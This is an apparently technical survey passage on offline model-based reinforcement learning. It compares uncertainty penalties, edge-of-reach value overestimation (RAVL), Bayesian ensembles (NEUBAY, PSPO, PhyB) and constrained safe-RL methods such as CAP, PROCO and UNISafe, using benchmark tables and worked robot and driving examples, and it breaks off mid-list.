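A penalty acts after the model is fitted, whereas VIPO, by Chen and colleagues, uses value during fitting. With an ordinary squared-error loss, an error of 7.1 degrees in the foot angle counts 2,500 times as much as an error of 0.14 degrees in the lean, so training a network with limited capacity prioritizes the foot angle. VIPO adds a loss for the gap between the value learned from the log and the value computed through the model, which is large for the lean error and small for the foot error.

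Both value estimates describe the logged behaviour, so the extra loss mainly corrects the model near the logged data. It gives the model no example of what happens after a full-torque lunge, which may be why Chen and colleagues still combine VIPO with a penalty.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Akgül and colleagues found that on Walker2d-random, MOPO's penalty fell short of the Bellman error by about 170 million on average, with similarly large variation between runs. This gap does not fit the usual account of model error. A robot that earns a few points per step cannot have a return anywhere near that large, so the value estimates themselves must have diverged.

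Sims and colleagues attribute such explosions to the length of the rollouts. They tested short rollouts in the true simulator, where every uncertainty penalty, including MOBILE's, is zero, so the test covers all the penalty methods. Each cell gives MOBILE's score with the learned model, followed by the score with the true dynamics.

| Body | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
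| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. HalfCheetah barely changes on two of its three datasets. Falling does not end a HalfCheetah episode, which may make the task more forgiving, but the experiment does not isolate the reason. Sims and colleagues also ran a test on Walker2d medium-expert, blending the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they tried penalty coefficients from 1 to 200.

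The cause is a group of states that a rollout can reach only in its last step. Suppose the log contains walking speeds up to 1.0 metres per second, one step can add at most 0.1, and rollouts last five steps. No policy can then exceed 1.4 before the fifth step. A transition from 1.38 to 1.46 may enter the training data, but no transition starts at 1.46, so training uses the value there without correcting it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

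An error ε in the value of a rollout's last state, at step k, provably adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t, so it shrinks little over a short rollout when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, if the network overrates the last state by 400, the state after the first step becomes overrated by 0.99⁴ × 400 ≈ 384. The policy then shifts towards actions that lead to the overrated last states, so more rollouts end there. Because one network computes all the values, raising the trained ones tends to raise the untrained ones too, which pushes the next targets higher still.

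Sims and colleagues tested this explanation on a small problem in which the state is a point on a plane and each action moves it by a chosen amount. Rollouts used the true dynamics, started inside a square, and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began heading for untried places. After about 160 rounds, it reached the edge and collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Correcting the values at only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the total, restored learning.

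This controlled test is strong evidence for the mechanism. To show that it also occurs on D4RL, Sims and colleagues trained in the ordinary learned model without any penalty. On Walker2d medium-expert, the value estimates rose beyond 10¹⁰, which would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. On the other two datasets they checked, the predicted rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. Model exploitation through inflated rewards therefore cannot explain the rise in value estimates.

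They conclude that uncertainty penalties work on D4RL largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so the penalty happens to discourage the policy from visiting them. The direct evidence that the penalty is higher in these states is weaker. Disagreement between separately trained value networks marks the edge-of-reach states, and MOPO's penalty correlates with it at 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah-medium. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

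The experiment with true dynamics is also partly artificial, because with a perfect model engineers could run the rollouts to the end. Ni and colleagues extend the analysis and use much longer rollouts as their remedy. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the trade-off that remains with an imperfect model, where short rollouts build up errors from untrained or biased value estimates and long ones build up errors from the model.

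### RAVL: caution in the value function

Sims and colleagues' own remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), keeps the short rollouts and removes the uncertainty penalty. It trains an ensemble of N value networks and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The networks give similar values for states that the rollouts train, but their values tend to differ for edge-of-reach states, where nothing corrects the errors. If ten networks' estimates for a trained state range from 99 to 101, taking the minimum lowers the value by about 1. If their estimates for an edge-of-reach state range from 60 to 500, taking the minimum removes most of the overestimate. For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.6 for the lowest of SAC's usual two. RAVL uses ten networks on all but one dataset,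 and an extra loss term keeps them from becoming too similar.

The same minimum is more restrictive in EDAC, the model-free method RAVL takes it from. EDAC's value networks are trained only on logged actions, so their estimates disagree wherever the new policy acts differently from the behaviour policy, and the minimum penalises those actions. RAVL's rollouts contain the new policy's own actions, so the minimum penalises only states that the rollouts do not reach, and the policy can depart further from the logged behaviour.

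With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table above, against 38.5 for the penalty methods. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on the usual twelve datasets, between MOPO's 70.3 and MOBILE's 80.0. It nearly matched MOBILE, the best penalty method, without measuring the dynamics models' uncertainty. Sims and colleagues report that RAVL needed a third as many training rounds as MOBILE on most datasets.

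The RAVL paper notes that the models for the main D4RL tasks are very accurate over short rollouts, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there, and model error may matter more elsewhere. RAVL does not protect against a model that is confidently wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that the walking robot keeps walking after a full-torque lunge, the rollouts include the states that follow, and all ten value networks learn the same inflated value of about 300.

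Experiments by RAVL's developers suggest that the two safeguards can work together. On V-D4RL, a benchmark that gives the learner camera images instead of measured states, they added RAVL's minimum to a method that already penalised disagreement between dynamics models. The average score rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain given the variation between runs, and scores fell on the two medium-replay datasets. They kept the uncertainty penalty in these runs because removing it made the results worse.

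## Is pessimism needed at all?

A method can score well on the benchmarks without an uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY, developed by Ni and colleagues, trains its policy on the average over 100 dynamics models and applies no penalty when they disagree. It matches MOBILE, which does use a penalty, on D4RL. But NEUBAY relies on other safeguards against model error, does worse on narrow logs, and produces a policy that may try uncertain actions on the real system. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failed trial.

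### The worst case and the average

The members of an ensemble are different guesses about the real system that all roughly fit the log. Let J(π, m) be the return of policy π if model m is right. The pessimistic principle chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over m of J(π, m) ]

The Bayesian principle gives each model a probability, usually the same for all, and chooses the policy with the best average:

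max over π of [ average over m of J(π, m) ]

Five models predict speeds of 0.4, 1.6, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.0 for the push-off from a deep crouch. Suppose that the walking robot can repeat the push-off at every step, that a poor one reduces speed but doesn't cause a fall, and that an ordinary stride always yields 1.0. The predictions for the push-off also average 1.0, but the lowest is 0.0, so the pessimistic choice is the stride.

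A policy with memory can do better than either. It pushes off once, observes the speed, and keeps pushing off only if that is faster than striding. Averaged over the five models, it earns 1.0 on the first step and (1.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 1.0)/5 = 1.32 on every later one. With γ = 0.99, its return is about 132, against 100 for strides alone. The policy with the best average return therefore generally needs memory, because past observations help identify which model is right.

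### A penalty as a softened worst case

The worst case over an ensemble can be very harsh, because a single bad model decides it. Ni and colleagues show how a penalty softens it. Imagine an adversary who picks the distribution of the next state to make the policy's future as bad as possible, but who pays α for every unit of KL divergence from a reference distribution m₀. The resulting value is

−α log E₀[ exp(−V(s′)/α) ] ≈ E₀[V(s′)] − Var₀[V(s′)]/(2α)

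where E₀ and Var₀ are the mean and variance under m₀. The approximation on the right is an average minus a penalty, and 1/(2α) plays the role of λ.

In one example, a step leaves the robot leaning close to its tipping point, so the possible next states are worth 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0. Their average is 60 and their variance is 2,400.

| α | Exact value | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
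| 100 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | −60 |

As α shrinks, the exact value approaches the true worst case of 0, while the penalty overshoots it. So only a mild penalty approximates a softened worst case.

The formula uses the variance of the next state's value, so the argument fits MOBILE better than MOPO, which penalises predicted noise in the state. The derivation also uses the true dynamics as m₀. In practice the ensemble's variance replaces the true variance, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, and it mixes the effects of missing data and real randomness. The formula explains why a penalty has this form, but it does not guarantee that a particular λ covers the model's error.

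MOReL's HALT state is closer to the hard version. Ni and colleagues prove that model-free methods that use only the values of logged actions are equivalent to assuming a similar worst case, in which every unlogged action leads to an inescapable state with the lowest possible reward.

### A lever that nobody has pulled

Ni and colleagues compared the two principles on their gambling task with two levers, where each pull pays 1 or 0. The log contains 1,000 pulls of one lever, which pays half the time, and none of the other. The ensemble spread is about ten times as large for the lever that nobody has pulled.

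The penalised policy trains on the predicted payout minus λ times the spread. Suppose the spread is 0.03 for the known lever and 0.3 for the untried one. Even in a model where the untried lever always pays, its penalised reward is 1 − 0.3λ, against 0.5 − 0.03λ for the known lever. Once λ exceeds about 1.9, the known lever has the higher penalised reward in every model, so the policy never pulls the untried one. Seeing the untried lever pay out would not change this, because training applied the same penalty to every pull.

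With λ = 0, the policy with memory tries the untried lever and then settles on whichever seems better. Ni and colleagues tested this policy in runs of 100 pulls, on levers that gave a reward with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. It collected slightly less reward than the penalised policy when the untried lever was worse, and far more when that lever was much better.

A simple rule gives a sense of the amounts. Pull the untried lever ten times, keep it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise go back to the known one. These are the expected average payouts per pull:

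| Untried lever pays with probability | Known lever only | Ten trial pulls, then choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | +0.49 |

The task favors exploration in two ways. First, a wasted pull loses at most half a unit of reward, while finding a good lever improves reward for the rest of the run. Second, the log covers as few levers as possible. If it had already covered the better lever, the trial pulls would have lost reward without any benefit.

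Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin on some problems with such lopsided logs. One plausible model that fits the log perfectly but is wrong elsewhere can make the worst-case guarantee meaningless, whereas an average gives that model only its share of the weight. The proof constructs a single example, so it does not show how common such problems are.

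It also assumes that the true dynamics are among the models. The full-torque lunge violates this assumption, and memory does not help once the robot has fallen.

### How NEUBAY works

Robots are harder than levers because prediction errors build up over a rollout. NEUBAY trains its policy as follows:

1. Train 128 networks on the log and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
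2. Pick a moment in a logged walk and give the policy everything recorded up to that point.
3. Pick one model at random and keep it for the whole rollout. MOPO picks a new one at each step, which would leave the policy no single model to identify.
4. Let the policy choose each action from the whole history. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.
5. Stop when the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions exceeds the largest value found in the log. The rollout also ends if the robot falls or the episode runs out of time.
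6. Train the policy and the value networks on both the logged and the simulated part of the sequence, with no penalty on the rewards.

On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Without a penalty, this length limits the value overestimation that short rollouts cause. If the last state's value is overestimated by 400, the first state's estimate rises by 210 when the rollout lasts 64 steps and by only 2 when it lasts 512.

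Such long rollouts need a model whose predictions stay within bounds. NEUBAY adds layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed size. The predicted state can then change only by a limited amount per step, so it cannot grow exponentially. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. Predictions can still be wrong within this limit, so the uncertainty threshold is still necessary.

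Averaging the scores that Ni and colleagues list for the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets shows how much depends on rollout length:

| When rollouts stop | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the largest uncertainty in the log | 80.1 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| At the 90th percentile of uncertainty in the log | 22.5 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

A stricter threshold might seem safer, but without a penalty it ruins the policy by cutting rollouts short.

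### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY is competitive on locomotion but trails the best model-based method on all four groups of tasks.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

MoMo is the anti-exploration method of Srinivasan and Knottenbelt. On seven of the 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the highest average score of all the methods compared:

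| Dataset | NEUBAY | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-random | 34.1 ± 6.8 | 27.9 |
| Walker2d-medium | 106.4 ± 23.0 | 95.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 99.3 ± 19.3 | 98.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 110.6 ± 0.7 | 109.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 114.8 ± 0.5 | 113.2 |
| NeoRL HalfCheetah-Medium | 81.1 ± 0.8 | 81.0 |
| Adroit hammer, cloned data | 14.4 ± 9.7 | 5.0 |

Only three of these leads are statistically significant, and three are smaller than one point. The standard deviations also matter to an engineer who will use the policy from a single training run. On Walker2d-medium, NEUBAY has a standard deviation of 23.0, compared with 0.4 for the runner-up.

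Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Penalties and other forms of caution therefore still have the advantage when the log comes from a reasonably good controller that always behaves in much the same way, which is probably true of many industrial logs.

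### Does the missing penalty explain the scores?

Comparisons between methods mix many design choices, so Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. The penalty is λ times the ensemble spread divided by its average in the log.

| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
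| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

On average, a small penalty makes no difference on D4RL and a large one lowers the score. The effects on individual datasets can be large, however. With λ = 0.2 the score on Hopper-medium rises from 54.2 to 105.8, and with λ = 0.04 the score on Hopper-random rises from 24.5 to 48.2. Choosing the best of the five values for each D4RL dataset would raise the average to 86.8, mostly because of these two datasets. But that choice requires the simulator, and picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain.

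In a second test, Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory. The D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 75.8, but the whole drop came from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. On the other eleven, the version without memory averaged 78.4 and the full version 77.4. The version without memory also scored slightly higher on NeoRL, at 66.8. The locomotion results therefore support long rollouts with a good stopping rule more than they support adaptation. Ni and colleagues suggest that in locomotion a single observation may often be enough to identify the model. But on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scores well above zero, removing the memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

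NEUBAY is also cautious in some ways. It stops simulating when uncertainty exceeds the largest value found in the logged data, weights logged data heavily for most datasets, and uses the lower of two value estimates drawn from a set of ten. Replacing that last component with ordinary soft actor-critic gives a D4RL average of 70.3. Ni and colleagues do not count such general remedies for overestimation as pessimism, but the remedies have some of the same effect.

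### Unequal weights: PSPO and PhyB

NEUBAY gives every model in its ensemble the same weight. Two other methods from 2026, which share a first author, weight the models by value in opposite ways.

PSPO, by Lin and colleagues, gives more weight to models that agree with the current value function. For each model, it computes the average squared gap F, over a batch of states and actions, between the learned Q(s, a) and the estimate r + γV(s′) that the model implies. The model's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), with β = 1. Three models with F equal to 0.5, 1 and 3 would get weights of 59%, 36% and 5%. The program then draws models with these probabilities to simulate transitions, a method called posterior sampling.

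Weighting the models equally lowered the score on all 18 D4RL datasets tested, by 2% to 68%. It is less clear that the unequal weights identify the more accurate models, because the value function trains on the models' own rollouts, and a model can agree with it because both contain the same error. On HalfCheetah, the weights were so uneven that the ten models had the effect of only 1.3 to 2 equally weighted ones, so little averaging over plausible models remained.

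PSPO has no uncertainty penalty and its policy has no memory, but it keeps the policy near the behaviour policy. Removing that constraint lowered every score, by 5% to 79%. The predicted returns were consistently higher than the real ones, so an engineer could not use them as a lower bound.

PhyB, the hybrid-belief method from the second paper by Lin and colleagues, is pessimistic by design. It averages the five lowest of ten models' value predictions, weighting each in proportion to exp(−q/λ), where q is the predicted long-run value and λ = 0.33. A model whose prediction is lower by 0.33 gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose prediction is lower by 3.3 gets about 22,000 times the weight. When the models disagree by more than a few points, the average is therefore close to the lowest prediction. The mixture still helps, since using a single model from the pessimistic five instead lowered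 the score on Walker2d medium-replay from 85.4 to 67.1.

| Method | Treatment of the ensemble | 18 D4RL datasets | The 12 usual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | favors agreement with the value function | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| PhyB | favors low predicted value | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| NEUBAY | equal weights | – | 80.1 |

The strongest earlier method in both papers, PMDB, averages 88.2 on the 18 datasets. PSPO and PhyB each score about three points higher with opposite approaches to pessimism, so we can't tell from the benchmark which approach is right. PhyB also beats two of NEUBAY's seven best scores, with 116.5 on Hopper medium-expert and 110.7 on Hopper medium-replay.

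The papers disagree about when pessimism helps. Lin and colleagues conclude from tests of PhyB that more pessimism is needed when the data are poor. Ni and colleagues found that heavy penalties significantly hurt NEUBAY's performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. The evidence for the first view is thin, since making PhyB more pessimistic improved its results on only one of three random datasets, by 3%. On medium-expert data, PhyB did better with less pessimism. Using all five models of a five-member ensemble raised its Hopper score from 116.5 to 119.9.

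### The cost of trying things out

An adaptive policy learns which model is right by acting on the real system. When the action is pulling a lever, the worst outcome is a few lost payouts. But in a chemical plant or a vehicle, one trial can destroy the equipment or injure someone, and later adaptation cannot undo that harm.

Maximising the average return across the models does not stop a policy from risking a fall. Suppose ordinary strides return 100, and a push-off leads to a faster gait that returns about 110, but a share p of the models predict a fall that reduces the return to zero. The push-off's average return is 110(1 − p), so the policy would choose it whenever p is below about 9%. Subtracting 1,000 from the return for a fall would lower that limit to about 0.9%, but only if some of the models predict the fall, and models trained on a log without falls may not.

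NEUBAY also has to repeat its trials in every episode, because its memory covers a single episode and its networks do not change in use. In the gambling task, the policy has to test the untried lever again in every run of 100 pulls.

The objection has limits, because a soft penalty does not prevent risky trials either. A large enough predicted gain outweighs the penalty, and a penalised policy still chooses the lunge when all the models share a mistake. Pessimism can also prepare a policy badly for a system that has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trained four policies with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty, then let them continue learning on the real task. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task was unchanged, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had shifted.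 The paper's method keeps a pool of such policies and chooses among them during use, which again requires interaction that some systems do not allow.

For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the uncertainty penalty back. This lowers scores on D4RL locomotion only a little, with no average loss at λ = 0.2 and a loss of seven points at λ = 1.

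## Does avoiding uncertainty keep the system within safety limits?

Avoiding uncertainty keeps a system safe only if the danger lies where data are missing. When the log contains many accidents, the ensemble members predict them well and agree, so the penalty there is close to zero. To keep harm below a limit, a learner needs a separate measure of harm and a constraint on it. Ensemble uncertainty can make that constraint more cautious, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 use it this way. But their guarantees assume that the models are accurate in some respect, and most need trials on the real system.

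### Harm that the models predict well

Suppose a delivery vehicle can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving earns a reward of 2 per step and has a 10% chance of scraping a parked car, after which the vehicle drives on. Slow driving earns 1 and never causes a scrape. The log holds thousands of steps at each speed, with hundreds of scrapes, so the models predict the results of both speeds well, and u is 0.01 for each.

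| λ | Fast, penalised reward | Slow, penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Driving fast scores 1 higher than driving slowly at every λ, so no penalty strength makes the policy slow down. With γ = 0.99, always driving fast has a return of 200 and causes a discounted total of 10 scrapes on average. MOReL's cut-off does not help, because it classifies both actions as known. MOBILE's penalty does not help either, because the models' estimates of long-run value match. Collecting more data on scrapes would only lower u further.

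An engineer could include harm in the reward by subtracting w for every scrape. Fast driving would then yield 2 − 0.1w per step, so slow driving would yield more once w exceeds 10. But the engineer would have to decide how much reward to subtract for each scrape, and people often find it easier to say how much harm they will accept.

### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit C to the usual decision problem. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form:

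maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ C

Let each scrape have a cost of 1, and set the limit C to 2. Always driving fast has a cost of 10, and always driving slowly has a cost of 0. The best policy within the limit drives fast on a random 20% of steps, which gives a cost of 2 and a return of 120. A common way to find such a policy is to adjust w during training, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. Here w settles at 10, where both speeds give the same return after the penalty.

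In the offline version, the log also records the cost of each transition. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the behaviour policies may have broken the limit. If they did, matching those policies or staying close to their actions is not enough to keep the system within it.

### Raising the predicted cost

A learned model can underestimate cost just as it can overestimate reward, and training within a limit favours policies whose cost the model underestimates. Ma and colleagues therefore apply MOPO's argument to the cost. If u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, then

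J_c(π) ≤ Ê[ Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γβ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where Ê averages over rollouts in the model and β is large enough to cover any possible long-run cost. A policy that keeps the right-hand side below C also keeps its real cost below C.

The theoretical coefficient is as large as MOPO's. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, γβ is 99. An uncertainty of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the cost of every step, so even slow driving has a predicted total discounted cost of 99. No policy meets the limit of 2. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical penalty can leave the problem without a solution.

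They do prove a guarantee for problems with few states and actions. With |S| states, |A| actions and n logged tries of a state-action pair, they set

u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

and the real cost then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tries of every action in every square, u is still 0.28.

In practice, a smaller coefficient κ replaces γβ. With κ = 1, slow driving has a predicted cost of 0.01 per step and fast driving 0.11. The policy may then drive fast on only 10% of steps, so its return falls from 120 to 110 and its real cost from 2 to 1. The uncertainty provides a safety margin, but we can't tell from the log whether it is wide enough.

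CAP tunes κ on the real system. After each episode, it raises κ if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP never broke the limit during training. On a HalfCheetah with a speed limit, it broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. In a car-racing game with camera images, where any skid counts as a violation, it broke the limit in 93.3 of 200 episodes. Fixed values of κ worked less well, because low values led to more violations and high values kept the policy from learning the task. An offline learner cannot measure the real cost, so it has to fix κ in advance.

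### Requiring every model to agree

A learner can instead require a policy to respect the limit under every model in a set. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) defines this as a limit on the worst case:

max over models m of J_c(π, m) ≤ C

Suppose the log contains less fast driving, and five models predict a 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20% chance of a scrape. The average prediction, 10%, would allow fast driving on 20% of steps, while the highest allows it on only 10%. Using the highest prediction requires no coefficient, and disagreement between the models matters only if it changes the predicted cost. But if the true chance is 30%, all five predictions are too low, and the policy's real cost is 3, above the limit of 2.

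Other offline methods build caution into the learned cost values by estimating them high, whereas pessimism about rewards means estimating them low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a policy's long-run cost, and uses their mean plus k standard deviations as a cautious estimate. If five networks predict 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, the mean is 1.8, and with k = 2 the cautious estimate is 2.08, just over the limit. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains its cost estimate to stay above a threshold for unsafe actions and for actions outside the log.

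### Limits that must hold in every state

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have a few very bad runs. For example, a policy with zero cost on 98% of its runs and the maximum cost of 100 on the other 2% has an average cost of 2. In their overview of model uncertainty, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that limits on expected cost are insufficient in many situations.

Stricter methods require the system to obey a rule in every state it visits. Let h(s) be positive if state s breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. Checking h for the current state is not enough, because a state can obey the rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. A vehicle at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. With a wall 20 metres ahead, the vehicle has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Offline Reinforcement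 Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a state feasible if some policy can obey the rule at every future step, and infeasible otherwise.

The test for feasibility uses the worst moment that lies ahead under the best possible policy:

V_h(s) = min over policies of [ max over future steps of h ]

A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Learning algorithms approximate this with a recursion similar to the one for ordinary values:

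Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }, where V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h(s′, a′) over the actions a′

An ordinary cost value adds up harm over time, but this one keeps only the worst step. The discount makes it less sensitive to distant harm. If h is −1 in permitted states and M in forbidden ones, a state t steps before an unavoidable crash has value γᵗ(M + 1) − 1. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the value is positive only up to 68 steps before the crash. Keswani and colleagues use M = 25, which extends the range to 324 steps.

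### Learning limits from a log without accidents

The log of a carefully run machine may contain no accidents, so a learner cannot estimate from it which states are dangerous. Operators may also stop a robot just before a collision, which leaves a last recorded state that is permitted but infeasible. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, designed a method called PROCO for such logs:

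1. A large language model receives a description of the safety rule and writes a function that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions ask for a cautious function that also labels states near the forbidden ones as unsafe.
2. PROCO tests the function on the log. If the log includes a few unsafe transitions, at most 100, the function must catch all of them. The share of safe states that it labels as unsafe must also lie within a set range. If the function fails, the language model writes another.
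3. An ensemble trained on the log simulates the current policy, with noise added to the actions. PROCO keeps only the rollouts that reach an unsafe state.
4. The program learns V_h from the log and these rollouts. For each simulated step, it uses the worst next state that any ensemble member predicts.
5. An existing algorithm for safe offline RL uses the result to train the policy.

Xue and colleagues prove that this procedure recognises every infeasible state if γ is close enough to 1, harm follows within a fixed number of steps, and the true next state is always among the members' predictions. They say real models rarely meet the last condition. A second theorem allows for model error, but its guarantee weakens with more error and more steps before the harm. The language model therefore also labels nearby states as unsafe, so that a simulated rollout needs fewer steps to reach one.

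PROCO was tested on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety rules, under a requirement of zero violations. On logs with only safe data, it reportedly improved safety performance by more than 400% over the original algorithms and imitation-based methods. This relative figure doesn't show how often the trained policies still broke the rules.

The method also depends on the models predicting the accident. A language model can recognise that a robot lying on the ground has fallen. But all five models of the walking robot predict that it keeps going after a full-torque lunge, so no rollout of the lunge contains a fall for the function to label.

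### Avoiding known failures and uncertain states together

UNISafe, the method from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, uses a fixed log to train a safety filter, which checks each action that another policy proposes. UNISafe learns from labelled failures and also treats any transition above an uncertainty threshold as a failure. It then computes the states from which the system can still avoid both kinds of failure. If a proposed action leads too close to either kind, a fallback policy takes over.

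In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The log contained 3,000 attempts, some of which failed. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful attempts | 71% | 28% | 1% |
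| Known failures and ensemble divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| COMBO, a conservative offline RL method | 47% | 41% | 12% |

These results are the most direct evidence on whether avoiding uncertainty is enough. Avoiding only uncertain states reduced failures from 41% to 28%, and also using the recorded failures reduced them to 20%. "Ensemble divergence" means the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the entropy of the members' combined prediction with the average entropy of their individual predictions. Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished attempts. MOPO's estimator, the largest predicted variance, was less effective than either. The researchers also adapted COMBO to learn the safety values with its usual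 conservative training but no measure of uncertainty, and this did not reduce failures.

Even the best of these filters failed in almost one attempt in five, so UNISafe reduces harm but does not meet a strict safety limit. Its calibration guarantee covers only false alarms, and the paper notes that a model can mispredict transitions that the filter classifies as familiar.

The threshold matters too. In a simpler driving test whose log contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

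### Other offline approaches

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) combines an ensemble of dynamics models with a statistical test. It either changes the model's transitions in unsafe states or trains the policy under cost limits, adjusting a weight like w for each limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's expected cost is no higher than the initial policy's. This guarantee comes from the test, so it does not require the ensemble to be accurate. But the guarantee is only relative to the initial policy, which may be unsafe.

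A dynamics ensemble may be unnecessary if the log already contains both safe and unsafe behaviour. FOCAL, a method from Keswani and colleagues, learns V_h directly from such a log. It trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce the coming violation in infeasible ones, while keeping its actions close to the logged ones. On DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe RL, FOCAL met the cost limits on every task tested, with returns equal to or higher than those of competing methods. This is a stronger published result than PROCO's for logs with many recorded violations, though PROCO addresses the harder case where violations are missing.

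### Filters that learn on the real system

Most ensemble-based filters are for safe exploration, where they block dangerous actions while a policy learns on the real system, so they solve a different problem from strictly offline control. Gronauer and Schmoeller da Roza (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, start with data from a safe controller. Their method uses an ensemble to plan ahead and correct the learning policy's actions, and it caused significantly fewer violations than comparable RL methods.

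The UPSi filter, from Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, adds an explicit limit on uncertainty. They argue that the earlier method neglects the risk of model exploitation where uncertainty is high. At each step, UPSi looks for the action closest to the proposed one from which a plan exists that meets three conditions:

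- Every state that the system might reach obeys the safety rule.
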